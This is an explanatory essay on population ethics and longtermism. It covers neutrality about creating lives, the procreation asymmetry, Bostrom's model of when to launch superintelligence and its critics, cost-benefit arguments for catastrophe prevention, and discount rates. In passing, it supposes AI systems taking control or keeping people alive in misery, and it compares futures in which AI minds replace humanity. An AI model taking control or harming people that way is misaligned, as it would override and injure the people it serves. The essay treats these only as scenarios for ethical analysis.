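An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that peace would give each of the eight billion people alive today 40 more units of welfare than extinction would, and that 10¹⁴ people would follow them at a welfare level of 10. In a third outcome, the present generation fares as badly as in extinction, but the same 10¹⁴ people somehow exist at a welfare level of 11. Compared with peace, the present generation loses 3.2 × 10¹¹ units and the later people gain 10¹⁴. If we rank outcomes that contain the same people by their total welfare, the third outcome is better than peace. But the third outcome differs from extinction only by adding neutral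 lives, so it isn't better than extinction. Since peace is worse than the third outcome, it can't be better than extinction either.

This result requires a neutral range with no upper limit. If the range stopped at 9, every life at 10 would improve the world, so peace would clearly be better than extinction and 10¹⁴ such lives would be worth a great deal. An opponent of longtermism who adopts neutrality therefore has to choose between a version that can't rank peace above extinction and one on which the number of future people matters whenever they live well enough.

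Steele uses the name "Anti-Longtermism" for the first problem, that enough extra good lives can cancel any gain to people who already exist. She returned to the subject in "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In her talk, she concludes that neutrality doesn't let us avoid longtermism, and that critics should instead ask whether our ordinary choices really have such enormous effects. Wilkinson reaches a similar conclusion in *How to neglect the long term*, based on a series of impossibility results. He suspects that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone has more serious drawbacks than accepting it, and that disputing its factual claims is more promising.

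### Explaining the asymmetry

The trouble may come from treating neutrality as a claim about how good outcomes are. The procreation asymmetry can instead be a claim about our reasons for action. It still needs an explanation, because if the misery in a possible life counts against creating it, the happiness in one would naturally seem to count in favour.

The most common explanation appeals to complaints. If you create Zeke, he can complain. If you decline to create a happy person, nobody exists to complain. Thomas shows that this proves too much. Suppose we can create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. Abel would have a complaint if we created them, and nobody would if we didn't, so it seems we must create no one. Any real future will contain some people like Abel, so on this reasoning we should positively want humanity to die out.

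Thomas avoids this with a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that require an action and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require us to create them, but they may justify creating them in spite of Abel. That seems right about ordinary parents, who know that some of their descendants will be unhappy and don't think this makes it wrong to have children.

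Frick (2020) argues in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* that our reasons to make someone's life go well depend on that person's existing. Promises are similar. Once you have made a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make extra promises just so that you can keep them. Frick therefore thinks it is a mistake to regard welfare as something to promote, so that more of it is always better. We can state the standard as "if this person exists, her life goes well". You meet it by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and you fail to meet it only by creating someone miserable.

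Frick must still address the non-identity problem by explaining why we should prefer the happier of two possible children if we have no reason to create either. He adds the Selection Requirement: if you are going to create one of two people, you have reason to create the one for whom you can better satisfy the standard that will then apply. So he can condemn depletion without saying that the happier generations had to exist.

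*Against Conditional Beneficence*, by Chappell, raises several objections to Frick's view. Frick accepts that the misery Zeke would suffer is a reason not to create him, even though Zeke doesn't exist and, if we act rightly, never will. Chappell asks why the happiness someone would enjoy can't be a reason to create her in the same way. He thinks Frick assumes the asymmetry here instead of explaining it. He also rejects the comparison with promises, because keeping a promise merely avoids something bad. If people are like promises, a human life can at best avoid being regrettable, which Chappell finds deeply disrespectful to people.

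The first objection is the better one. The analogy with promises shows that some reasons have the structure Frick describes, but not that reasons of welfare do. The charge of disrespect is less fair, because you can love your daughter and do everything you can for her without believing that, before she existed, there was a reason to have her for her own sake.

Chappell has a more technical worry about the Selection Requirement. Suppose we could create one of two children. The first has a condition that limits how well her life could go, and she would reach that limit. The second would have a much better life that still fell short of the best possible for her. If each child has her own standard, we would fully satisfy the first child's and only partly satisfy the second's, which suggests that we should create the first. The same reasoning might favour perfectly contented worms over almost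 perfectly happy people. Frick can use a single scale for everyone, but then he has to explain why a happy chicken's life falls short because it lacks the richness of a human one. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, examine his account critically but still find it more plausible than earlier ones.

### The asymmetry under uncertainty

Nobody knows in advance whether a child will be happy. If we counted the chance of misery against having her and ignored the chance of happiness, it would be wrong to have almost any child. Thomas develops a version of the asymmetry that avoids this conclusion.

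Take two options, A and B, with at least as many people in A. He calls people who exist either way "necessary" and the others "contingent". The view he sketches compares the options by adding three terms:

advantage of A = W + m × (a − b) + (e × a, if a is negative)

W is the total amount by which the necessary people are better off in A than in B. B has m contingent people with average welfare b. A has m + e contingent people with average welfare a. The second term compares equal numbers of contingent people, so better lives count even when different people live them. The third term covers the e extra people and is zero when their lives would be good on average.

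When we add Eve and Cain at 10 and Abel at −1, nobody else is affected, m is zero, and the average is positive. All three terms are zero, so we may add them or not. If adding happy people makes Adam one unit worse off, the first term is −1 and nothing offsets it, so we shouldn't add them. Thomas calls such views "hard". On a "soft" view, the happy lives would justify Adam's loss, and either option would be permissible.

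For risky choices, we use expected numbers and expected total welfare. A child with a 99% chance of a life at welfare 10 and a 1% chance of a life at −100 has an expected welfare of 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. That is positive, so the risk of misery alone doesn't make it wrong to have her.

Thomas proves that three principles, together with what a theory implies when outcomes are certain, determine what it implies when they are risky. Suppose a coin toss affects how people fare. The first principle is that swapping what one person gets on heads with what they get on tails, in both options, makes no difference to which option we should choose. The second and third are that swapping two people's results in both options, or giving everyone the same number of exact copies, makes no difference either.

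The formula treats longtermism's two main goals differently. Under it, preventing an extinction that harms nobody has no value, and the present generation shouldn't give up anything to do it, but improving the lives of future people can have enormous value. If humanity has an 80% chance of producing 10¹⁴ more people, raising their average welfare from 10 to 10.001 is worth 0.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.001 = 8 × 10¹⁰ units. That equals ten units for each of the eight billion people alive today, as much as a whole life at welfare 10.

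### Whether extinction deprives anyone

Torres has argued that being extinct can't be bad, because nobody would exist to experience it or to miss the happiness that never came. Chappell replies that the same reasoning would show that death can't harm you. Death can be much worse for you than living on, even though you aren't there to experience being dead. In his view, extinction is likewise bad compared with a flourishing future.

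This shows that a loss doesn't have to be felt, but not that extinction deprives anyone. If you die early, we can compare your life with the longer one you would have had, but if someone never exists, there is no one to make the comparison for. Torres can therefore accept what Chappell says about death and still deny that people who never exist lose anything. Chappell also needs the claim that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and the best evidence for that is the non-identity problem.

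Torres's cases are more persuasive than the argument about experience. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres imagines that Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years, while Suzy builds a technology that will stop a million people from being born at that time. If we count only the welfare lost, the two acts can be equally bad. By the same measure, leaving aside the survivors' grief, your best friend's death would be no worse than if a stranger who would have been equally happy were never born. Torres thinks this treats people as interchangeable containers of value.

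Chappell agrees that there is a large difference. If a child is drowning, deciding to have a child of your own is no substitute for saving her. He proposes a hybrid view, on which we have strong reasons to care about particular people who exist anyway and weaker reasons to add good lives to the world. This view explains why Joey's crime is worse than Suzy's without implying that the missing lives have no value.

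On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 saves 100 future lives if spent on AI safety, or 0.025 present lives if spent on mosquito nets. Suppose the second kind of reason is so weak that allowing a future life to exist matters only a thousandth as much as saving someone from malaria. AI safety then does as much good as saving 0.1 present lives, four times as much as the nets. It falls behind only if a future life counts for less than one four-thousandth of a present one. So if their guess about what the money achieves is roughly right, longtermists can give up a good deal of the total view and keep their conclusion.

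### When AI replaces humanity

People who see no loss when happy lives are never created may still object strongly to a future full of AI minds. This table compares the earlier example of a human future, with 10¹⁴ people at a welfare level of 10, to three alternatives. It assumes that the AI minds are sentient and leaves out effects on people alive now. It uses Thomas's formula for the wide view, and for the narrow view it counts only the suffering of minds whose lives are worse than nothing.

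| Instead of the human future | Total view | Wide view with the asymmetry | Narrow view with the asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody lives | Loss of 10¹⁵ | No loss | No loss |
| 10¹⁵ AI minds at 2 | Gain of 10¹⁵ | Loss of 8 × 10¹⁴ | No loss |
| 10¹⁵ AI minds at −2 | Loss of 3 × 10¹⁵ | Loss of 3 × 10¹⁵ | Loss of 2 × 10¹⁵ |

As before, the total view favours the takeover in the middle row. On the wide view, the extra minds count for nothing, so we compare equal numbers of AI minds and humans, and the AI minds have much worse lives than the humans would have had. Someone who rejects the value of extra lives can therefore have more reason than a totalist to oppose an AI takeover.

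The same column contains Broome's puzzle. An empty future is no worse than the human one and no better than the mediocre AI one, but the human future is better than the AI one. For this reason, Thomas limits his talk to choices between two options. For larger sets, he suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, since majority votes can produce similar cycles.

On all three views, a vast population of miserable minds is a catastrophe. Thomas concludes from his own work that a great many theories support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. The extent of that support varies, however. If most AI minds were happy and a tenth were in agony, the average might still be positive. Adding such a population to an otherwise empty universe would be permissible on Thomas's formula but wrong on a strict complaints view.

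If human survival makes a miserable machine civilisation possible, the asymmetry also implies that preventing extinction could be a mistake, because the happy lives that survival might bring don't count.

### Uncertainty between theories

None of these theories is certain, so many of us will give some credence to neutrality and some to the total view. One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind, by multiplying the value of each option on each theory by our credence in that theory and adding up the results.

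Suppose you are 99% confident in a simple version of neutrality on which future lives count for zero, and 1% confident in the total view. On the same figures as before, and again leaving out people alive today, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives on the total view and none on the neutral view. Weighted by your confidence in each view, the result is 0.01 × 100 = 1 life, 40 times what the nets save on either theory. A credence of one in 4,000 in the total view would make AI safety and the nets equal. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the size of the future, one in 40 trillion would be enough.

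In 2017 Greaves and Ord argued that this method systematically favours total and critical-level views as the number of lives at stake grows, even if you think those views are probably false. Many people see this as a reason to reject the method. The total view would decide every large question because its supporters think so much is at stake, however poor the arguments for it. The same problem arises with tiny probabilities of enormous prizes, except that here the tiny probability is that a moral theory is true.

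The method also assumes that we can measure both theories on one scale, so that a life saved is worth the same on each. We could instead give every theory an equal range, scoring its best option 1 and its worst 0. In a choice between AI safety and nets, AI safety then wins only if your credence in the total view is above 50%. But the scores depend on which other options are available. If we add a project that is a million times better than AI safety on the total view, AI safety and nets both score close to zero on that view, and even a little credence in neutrality could decide between them. Bostrom has proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates would bargain, and those for the total view might concede most issues in return for some spending on extinction risk.

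Broome's argument is also a problem for the calculation, which gave future lives a value of zero on the neutral theory. He showed that a neutral range can't be treated as a value of zero. If the theory implies that two outcomes are incommensurable, there is no number to multiply.

Giving more weight to moral theories with higher stakes may not favour survival. If you had a 1% credence in the total view and a 2% credence in an anti-natalist theory on which each future life was as bad as the total view makes it good, multiplying credences by stakes would favour extinction. Kruus finds in *Axiological Cluelessness* that if we are ignorant enough about whether the future is good or bad overall, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. A longtermist who appeals to moral uncertainty therefore has to argue that theories on which survival is good deserve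 more credence than those on which it is terrible.

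## What people alive now stand to gain and lose

If only existing people count, an AI catastrophe would still be terrible, because it could cut short eight billion lives. But most of these people will die within decades anyway, and a superintelligence that worked for us might save many of them. Delaying it could therefore let many people die, which matters greatly on this view but barely on the total view.

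### Safety against speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that on the total view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The loss from extinction is much smaller for a utilitarian who counts only existing people. Six billion people were alive when Bostrom wrote, with an average of perhaps 40 years left, so they would have lost about 240 billion years of life in a sudden extinction. He put this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't automatically come before everything else.

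That calculation assumes that nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space. Bostrom thought it unwise to assume less than a 1% chance that some of us will, because technological forecasts have often been wrong. In that case, some of us might live for an enormously long time with much greater mental powers. We would then have far more to lose, both from extinction and from dying of old age before the technology arrived. He concluded that a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, while someone who counts only existing people has to balance the two.

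### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to weigh what people alive now could gain from superintelligence against what they could lose. He compares building it to a dangerous operation for a heart patient, who might die on the operating table but will die of the disease without surgery. He prefers this to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette, because you can survive Russian roulette by refusing to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

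His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability of failure. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

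(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching today with never launching, and it leaves out future generations. It doesn't show that we should accept such a risk if we could wait and reduce it. Bostrom also warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

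### How long to wait

He then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. If p(t) is the risk of failure after t years, the average person's expected years of life are

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)) × 1,400

The first term is the years of life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance that they survive until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the years they would gain if it did.

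Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives people 700 expected years of life. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 19% and people can expect about 910 years. By then, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But people would also have a 2.5% chance of dying that year, and in about four-fifths of those cases the launch would have saved them, so waiting no longer helps.

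In the model, when the risk is already low, a year's delay reduces expected life by about 34 years, and a percentage point of risk reduces it by 14. Cutting the risk by one point is then worth a delay of about five months, compared with over 10 million years on the total view.

The best time to launch depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If the risk started at 50% and halved each year, the best wait would be 3.9 years, and the risk at launch would be about 3%. If it fell by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately and accept the 50% risk, because too many of them would die before waiting made much difference. They should also launch immediately if the risk started at 5%, the median in one survey of AI researchers, and fell by a tenth each year.

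Bostrom adds several complications. Here is how they change the first example, using his formulas:

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for 3% less per year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year of good life adds less than the one before | 8.4 years | 21% |

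Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries of life that a successful launch would add. But it can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement soon. People are also more cautious when each added year of life is worth less to them than the one before. Few of us would accept a coin toss that either doubled our remaining lifespan or killed us immediately. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from research in health economics.

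The best wait depends little on the figure of 1,400 years, which looks arbitrary. If a successful launch let people live for a million years, the best wait in the first example would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. A longer life increases the loss from extinction and the loss from dying too soon by almost the same proportion.

A more serious problem is that the model gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. This produces the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the population. With that death rate, the best wait in the first example is about 20 years. The true answer would be between 9 and 20 years, because people alive now would become more likely to die as they aged. Even if all its other assumptions hold, the model probably makes haste look better than it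 is.

### Who gains most from an early launch

Old and sick people have less time to wait than the young. In the first example, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch after about four months, and someone with sixty years left after almost 13 years. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose.

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Since the old, the sick and the poor tend to gain most from an early launch, Bostrom thinks this view favours a shorter wait. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

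One could reply that an old person has already had a full life, while a child who died in a failed launch would lose almost everything. If years after about seventy added little, the best wait would be much longer. Bostrom rejects this because we associate old age with illness and loneliness, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that a person's eightieth year matters as much as their twentieth.

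### Pausing at the right time

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study the system and use it to help with the research. Progress should slow again after the easier problems are solved. A pause is therefore likely to achieve most just before full deployment, and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts for months or a few years. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers reach such a system quickly and then take more time before fully deploying it.

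The pause also gives developers time to run tests. In one model, they initially consider seven levels of risk equally likely, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk. Passing the first test would lower the average to about 20%, and failing it would raise the average to about 80%. The best plan is therefore to choose the launch date based on the results. This works only if the people in charge are willing to stop after a bad result.

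Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. If hardware kept improving, progress could be explosive once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up. He admits that any such lead is now only a few months, which is far too short in the first example.

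### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this argument alarming, especially from Bostrom, who did so much to draw attention to existential risk. Häggström expects most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. But he is right that Bostrom assigns people preferences about risk and long life without finding out whether they have them.

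Häggström also points out that the paper never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. The surgery comparison supports him, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. A patient who refuses an operation also doesn't stop anyone else from having one, whereas launching superintelligence would impose the same gamble on everyone.

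Many existing people care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and grandchildren want their grandparents to live. But he leaves out people who want humanity to continue after them. If people in the first example would give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

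Other critics note that failure could be worse than death, because AI systems, or people who controlled them, might keep everyone else alive in misery. If failure meant living through 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%.

How the years are distributed among people also makes no difference in the model. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. It would then be a slight improvement to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, compared with 40 now. Hardly anyone would accept this. If extra years have diminishing value, the trade no longer looks worthwhile, but the highest acceptable share of deaths under the model only drops to about 93%.

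Better medicine might extend our lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. If we knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay to work on safety would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would today. Critics complain that he gives no probability for such a breakthrough. He has replied that longevity research has made slow progress so far, though he would welcome more of it.

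Häggström also complains that Bostrom can present the paper as a mere calculation when challenged, while many readers will take it as advice to hurry. Bostrom has answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and regards it as one voice in a moral parliament. He worked out the impersonal view in the same way in earlier papers. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the slogan, which is advice to developers to move quickly and leaves out the condition "if future generations don't count".

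### The cost-benefit case for safety

People alive now can also gain a lot from efforts to prevent catastrophe. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter.

They start with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

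1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%

Spread evenly, this is about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley count a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion of the roughly nine billion people they expect by 2035. An average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is then about 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1%. That is around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, which governments already spend a great deal to reduce.

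The AI part of this figure is the least certain. Ord's 10% covers existential catastrophes of every kind, including some in which AI takes control but leaves most people alive. Still, the case for spending more can hold even if the risk is much lower. Greaves and MacAskill's guesses imply that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If that catastrophe would have killed everyone alive today, the spending saves 80,000 existing people in expectation, at $12,500 each. Mosquito nets are better value, at $4,000 per life. But this estimate assumes a 0.1% risk. If the risk is 5%, AI safety costs $250 per life and is much better value, even counting only people alive today.

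The spending meets the US government's standard even more easily. On the lower risk estimate, the same $1 billion would save about 3,400 Americans in expectation, at roughly $300,000 each, and US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. The result still depends on the guess about what the money achieves, and it assumes the catastrophe would come while most of today's population is alive.

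Shulman and Thornley think this argument suits democracies better than the longtermist one, which "overshoots". The total view can require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and most voters would refuse. They believe a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. If so, longtermists would lose little by supporting the cost-benefit policy.

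Some projects, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, would help future generations but do little for us. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund such projects to the extent that present people are willing to pay for them. Longtermists could then try to persuade voters to care more about future generations, instead of asking officials to overrule voters.

### A personal stake in the far future

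In *Prudential Longtermism*, in the same volume, Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest a different argument for longtermism that counts only existing people. If some of us might live for an extremely long time, the far future matters for our own sakes.

The paper defines the far future as everything after the next 100 years. The weak version of its thesis is that more of a person's expected wellbeing lies in the far future than before it. The strong version is that the far future matters overwhelmingly more, defined as at least 10,000 times as many expected years.

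Weak prudential longtermism requires surprisingly little optimism. A 30-year-old American can expect about 50 more years. If medicine stopped ageing but accidents and disease still killed 0.13% of people each year, life expectancy would be about 770 years, of which roughly 94 would fall in the next century. Let q be the chance that the treatment arrives in time and works. More expected years then lie in the far future if

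(770 − 94) × q > 94 × q + 50 × (1 − q)

This is true if q is above 8%. Many people would put the chance lower, since a treatment that works may come too late or help only those who start young.

The strong version would require a life expectancy of about a million years, and therefore a yearly risk of death of one in a million or less. Stopping ageing isn't enough, because people who never age can still die in accidents. Freezing people's brains in the hope of reviving them has the same limitation, because a revived brain can still be destroyed.

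Running a copy of someone's mind on a computer might allow them a far longer life. But the copy might not be conscious, and over thousands of years it might lose every memory of that person's life. Whether the person would still have a reason to care about the copy depends on what matters in survival. If direct links such as memory are required, that reason fades as the links disappear, but if an unbroken chain of such links is enough, it could last for as long as the copy runs.

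Gustafsson and Kosonen say that a small chance of success is enough for some of these technologies, and they don't claim that any of them is likely to work. The strong version may therefore depend on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit, which some people will distrust for the same reasons they distrust fanaticism. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that existing people should choose safety over speed, because the prospect of a very long life gives them more reason both to avoid extinction and to hurry.

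### Where the two outlooks agree and divide

Both outlooks support safety research, which can shorten the wait for people alive now. In Bostrom's model, if researchers cut the risk by half each year instead of by a tenth, people alive now could expect about 1,230 years of life instead of 910. Later generations would benefit even more, because the risk at launch would be 3% instead of 19%. Both outlooks also support testing before deployment, a pause when the tests go badly, and work on other dangers such as engineered pandemics.

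They disagree about how much risk from AI should remain when the waiting ends. On the total view, delay does serious harm mainly if something else might destroy us in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and tends to increase it otherwise. If other existential risks come to 0.1% a year and a successful launch would end them, and the risk from AI starts at the same 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a total utilitarian would wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI was just under 1%. In Bostrom's model, well over half of the people alive today would have died by then.

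Someone who gives moral weight only to people alive now could still support the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI, if the extra time made the technology safer fast enough.

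## Discount rates and the weight of later lives

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later costs and benefits count for less. Governments use rates of a few per cent when deciding whether to build railways and flood defences. At such rates, nearly everything beyond the next few centuries counts for almost nothing. Economists discount for several reasons, and longtermists can accept most of them, even though the result seems to contradict their premise that the value of future lives does not shrink with time.

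### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build the rate from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, which is also the lowest safe return a public project must earn to be worth what people give up for it. The yearly growth rate of consumption is g, and η (eta) describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The yearly discount rate on welfare itself is δ (delta).

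Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, so that people are twice as rich in 35 years. If η is 1, an extra £100 will then do half as much good as it does today, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. Multiplying η by the growth rate, g, gives a discount rate of 2% or 4% a year. We do more good by spending the £100 now than by passing it on to richer people, unless we can invest it at a return higher than the discount rate.

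The term ηg is no reason to care less about future people's welfare. It converts pounds into welfare, so it doesn't apply when we compare one happy life directly with another. If people in 2300 are richer than we are, their lives will probably be better, so it would be a greater loss if they never lived. If a catastrophe instead left later generations poorer than us, g would be negative, making the whole term negative, and an extra £100 would do more good for them than for us.

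The disagreement is therefore about δ, the rate at which future welfare is discounted, which has two parts. One is pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight only because it occurs later. The other is the chance that nobody will be left to benefit. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will die out before anyone can use a new dam, the dam's expected benefits are 10% lower, and longtermists have no reason to deny this reduction. But an expected number of future lives should already allow for extinction, so anyone who uses that number to calculate the value of the future shouldn't discount for extinction again.

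### What small rates do to a long future

At a constant rate, welfare t years from now has this share of the weight of present welfare:

weight = 1 / (1 + δ)^t

| δ per year | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years | An endless steady future counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Infinitely many years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 37% | 1/21,000 | 100 years |
| 1.5% | 23% | 1/2,900,000 | 67 years |

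The last column gives the total weight of all future years, which is 1/δ. Thorstad's formula for a constant risk of extinction has the same form.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, the million-year future behind Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate counts for as much as one undiscounted century, so its 10¹⁴ lives are worth 10¹⁰ present ones. On their other guesses, $100 spent on AI safety then does as much good as saving 0.01 present lives, less than half as much as $100 spent on mosquito nets. At 0.1%, it does as much good as saving 0.1 lives, four times as much as the nets. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 5% instead of 0.1%, AI safety does more good than the nets at either discount rate.

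Discounting reduces the larger estimates much more. Suppose our descendants fill the Milky Way and live all of its 10³⁶ lives 100,000 years from now. Even at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, these lives would together count for less than a millionth of one present life. A civilisation that spreads through space grows roughly with the cube of time, but the weight of each member shrinks exponentially, so at any constant rate above zero their combined weight eventually falls towards zero.

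### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. Henry Sidgwick, a leading utilitarian of the previous generation, had already argued that the time at which people live can't affect how much their happiness matters from a universal point of view.

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit imagine that you have just turned 21 and learn that you will soon die of cancer because one evening Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this to you. Yet at a discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would have counted for as much as about 700 million deaths today, so her dessert could easily have outweighed your life.

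Longtermists often compare time with space. Most of us think that a child's suffering matters as much if she lives thousands of miles away. *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (Bramble, 2023) quotes a similar example from Greaves, about a child who will suffer terribly in 300 years. If we could predict her suffering and do as much about it as we could for a child today, it would be strange to think it less important just because it is in the future.

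Bramble doesn't dispute this, but he thinks it misdescribes what longtermists want. If an asteroid were going to destroy the Earth in 200 years, longtermists would urge us to deflect it so that later people can exist, rather than conclude that there will be no later people to worry about. So rejecting pure time preference isn't enough to show that extinction would be a huge loss, because longtermists also have to reject Narveson's neutrality about making happy people.

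### Observed behaviour, votes and official rates

The best-known dispute over δ is about climate change. The economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern disagree about how quickly to cut emissions, and Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022) traces much of that disagreement to their views on discounting. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5%, while Stern set it at 0.1%, and only to allow for the risk of human extinction. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% per century.

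Nordhaus wanted the overall discount rate to match the returns that people demand on real investments, and complained that Stern's impartiality came from the British utilitarian tradition. But one can reject pure time preference without being a utilitarian. Mogensen points out that John Rawls, the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the last century, also rejected pure time preference.

People don't discount the future at a single rate that economists could copy. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of 33% a year, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. A benefit ten years away keeps about 6% of its weight at the first rate and 61% at the second. The experiments also suggest that people are less patient about health than about money, and another study found that people were more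 patient when surrounded by natural landscapes than by cities.

Besides, these are mostly choices about people's own money and health. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) explains why this matters. If what is good for you is getting what you prefer, and you want your basketball team to win sooner rather than later, your impatience counts even if you can't defend it. Different generations are different people, so no single person's impatience could settle how to compare them.

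Present voters may care less about distant generations, and one could argue that a democratic government should respect that. Parfit replied by separating the question of whether a community is right to care less about the remote effects of its policies from the question of whether its government should overrule it if it does. Respect for democracy bears only on the second question. Voters can be wrong about the first, particularly when the people who would be harmed can't vote.

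Experts disagree widely about δ. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed more than 200 of them, mostly economists who had published on discounting. Their recommended rates of pure time preference ranged from 0 to 8%, with an average of 1.1% and a median of 0.5%, but the most common answer was zero. They agreed more about the overall rate, r. Although their answers ranged from 0 to 10%, more than three-quarters found the median of 2% acceptable. This agreement gives critics of longtermism only limited support, because someone can reach 2% entirely through ηg, with δ at zero.

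The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to judging public projects, set a standard discount rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growing wealth. The rate fell in stages after 30 years, reaching 1% after 300. For effects on health and life, the Treasury removed the wealth component and started at 1.5%, since an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

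The Treasury's 1% covered the yearly chance of any event that would wipe out a project's returns or change them beyond recognition, including a major war or a new technology that made the project obsolete. If it were the chance of extinction alone, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next century. It makes sense to count obsolescence when discounting the returns from a railway, but obsolescence is no reason to expect fewer people in the year 3000.

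### Caring more about nearer generations

Partiality offers a better argument for δ, because it doesn't assume that later people matter less. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, without thinking she has higher moral status or that everybody else should care about her as much as he does. The next generation are our children, and we think parents may favour their children. Perhaps we may also favour our grandchildren, but by less, and so on down the generations. He calls this view discounting for kinship.

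Parfit had dismissed the idea in about a page, arguing that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but you have a much stronger reason not to if that person is your own child.

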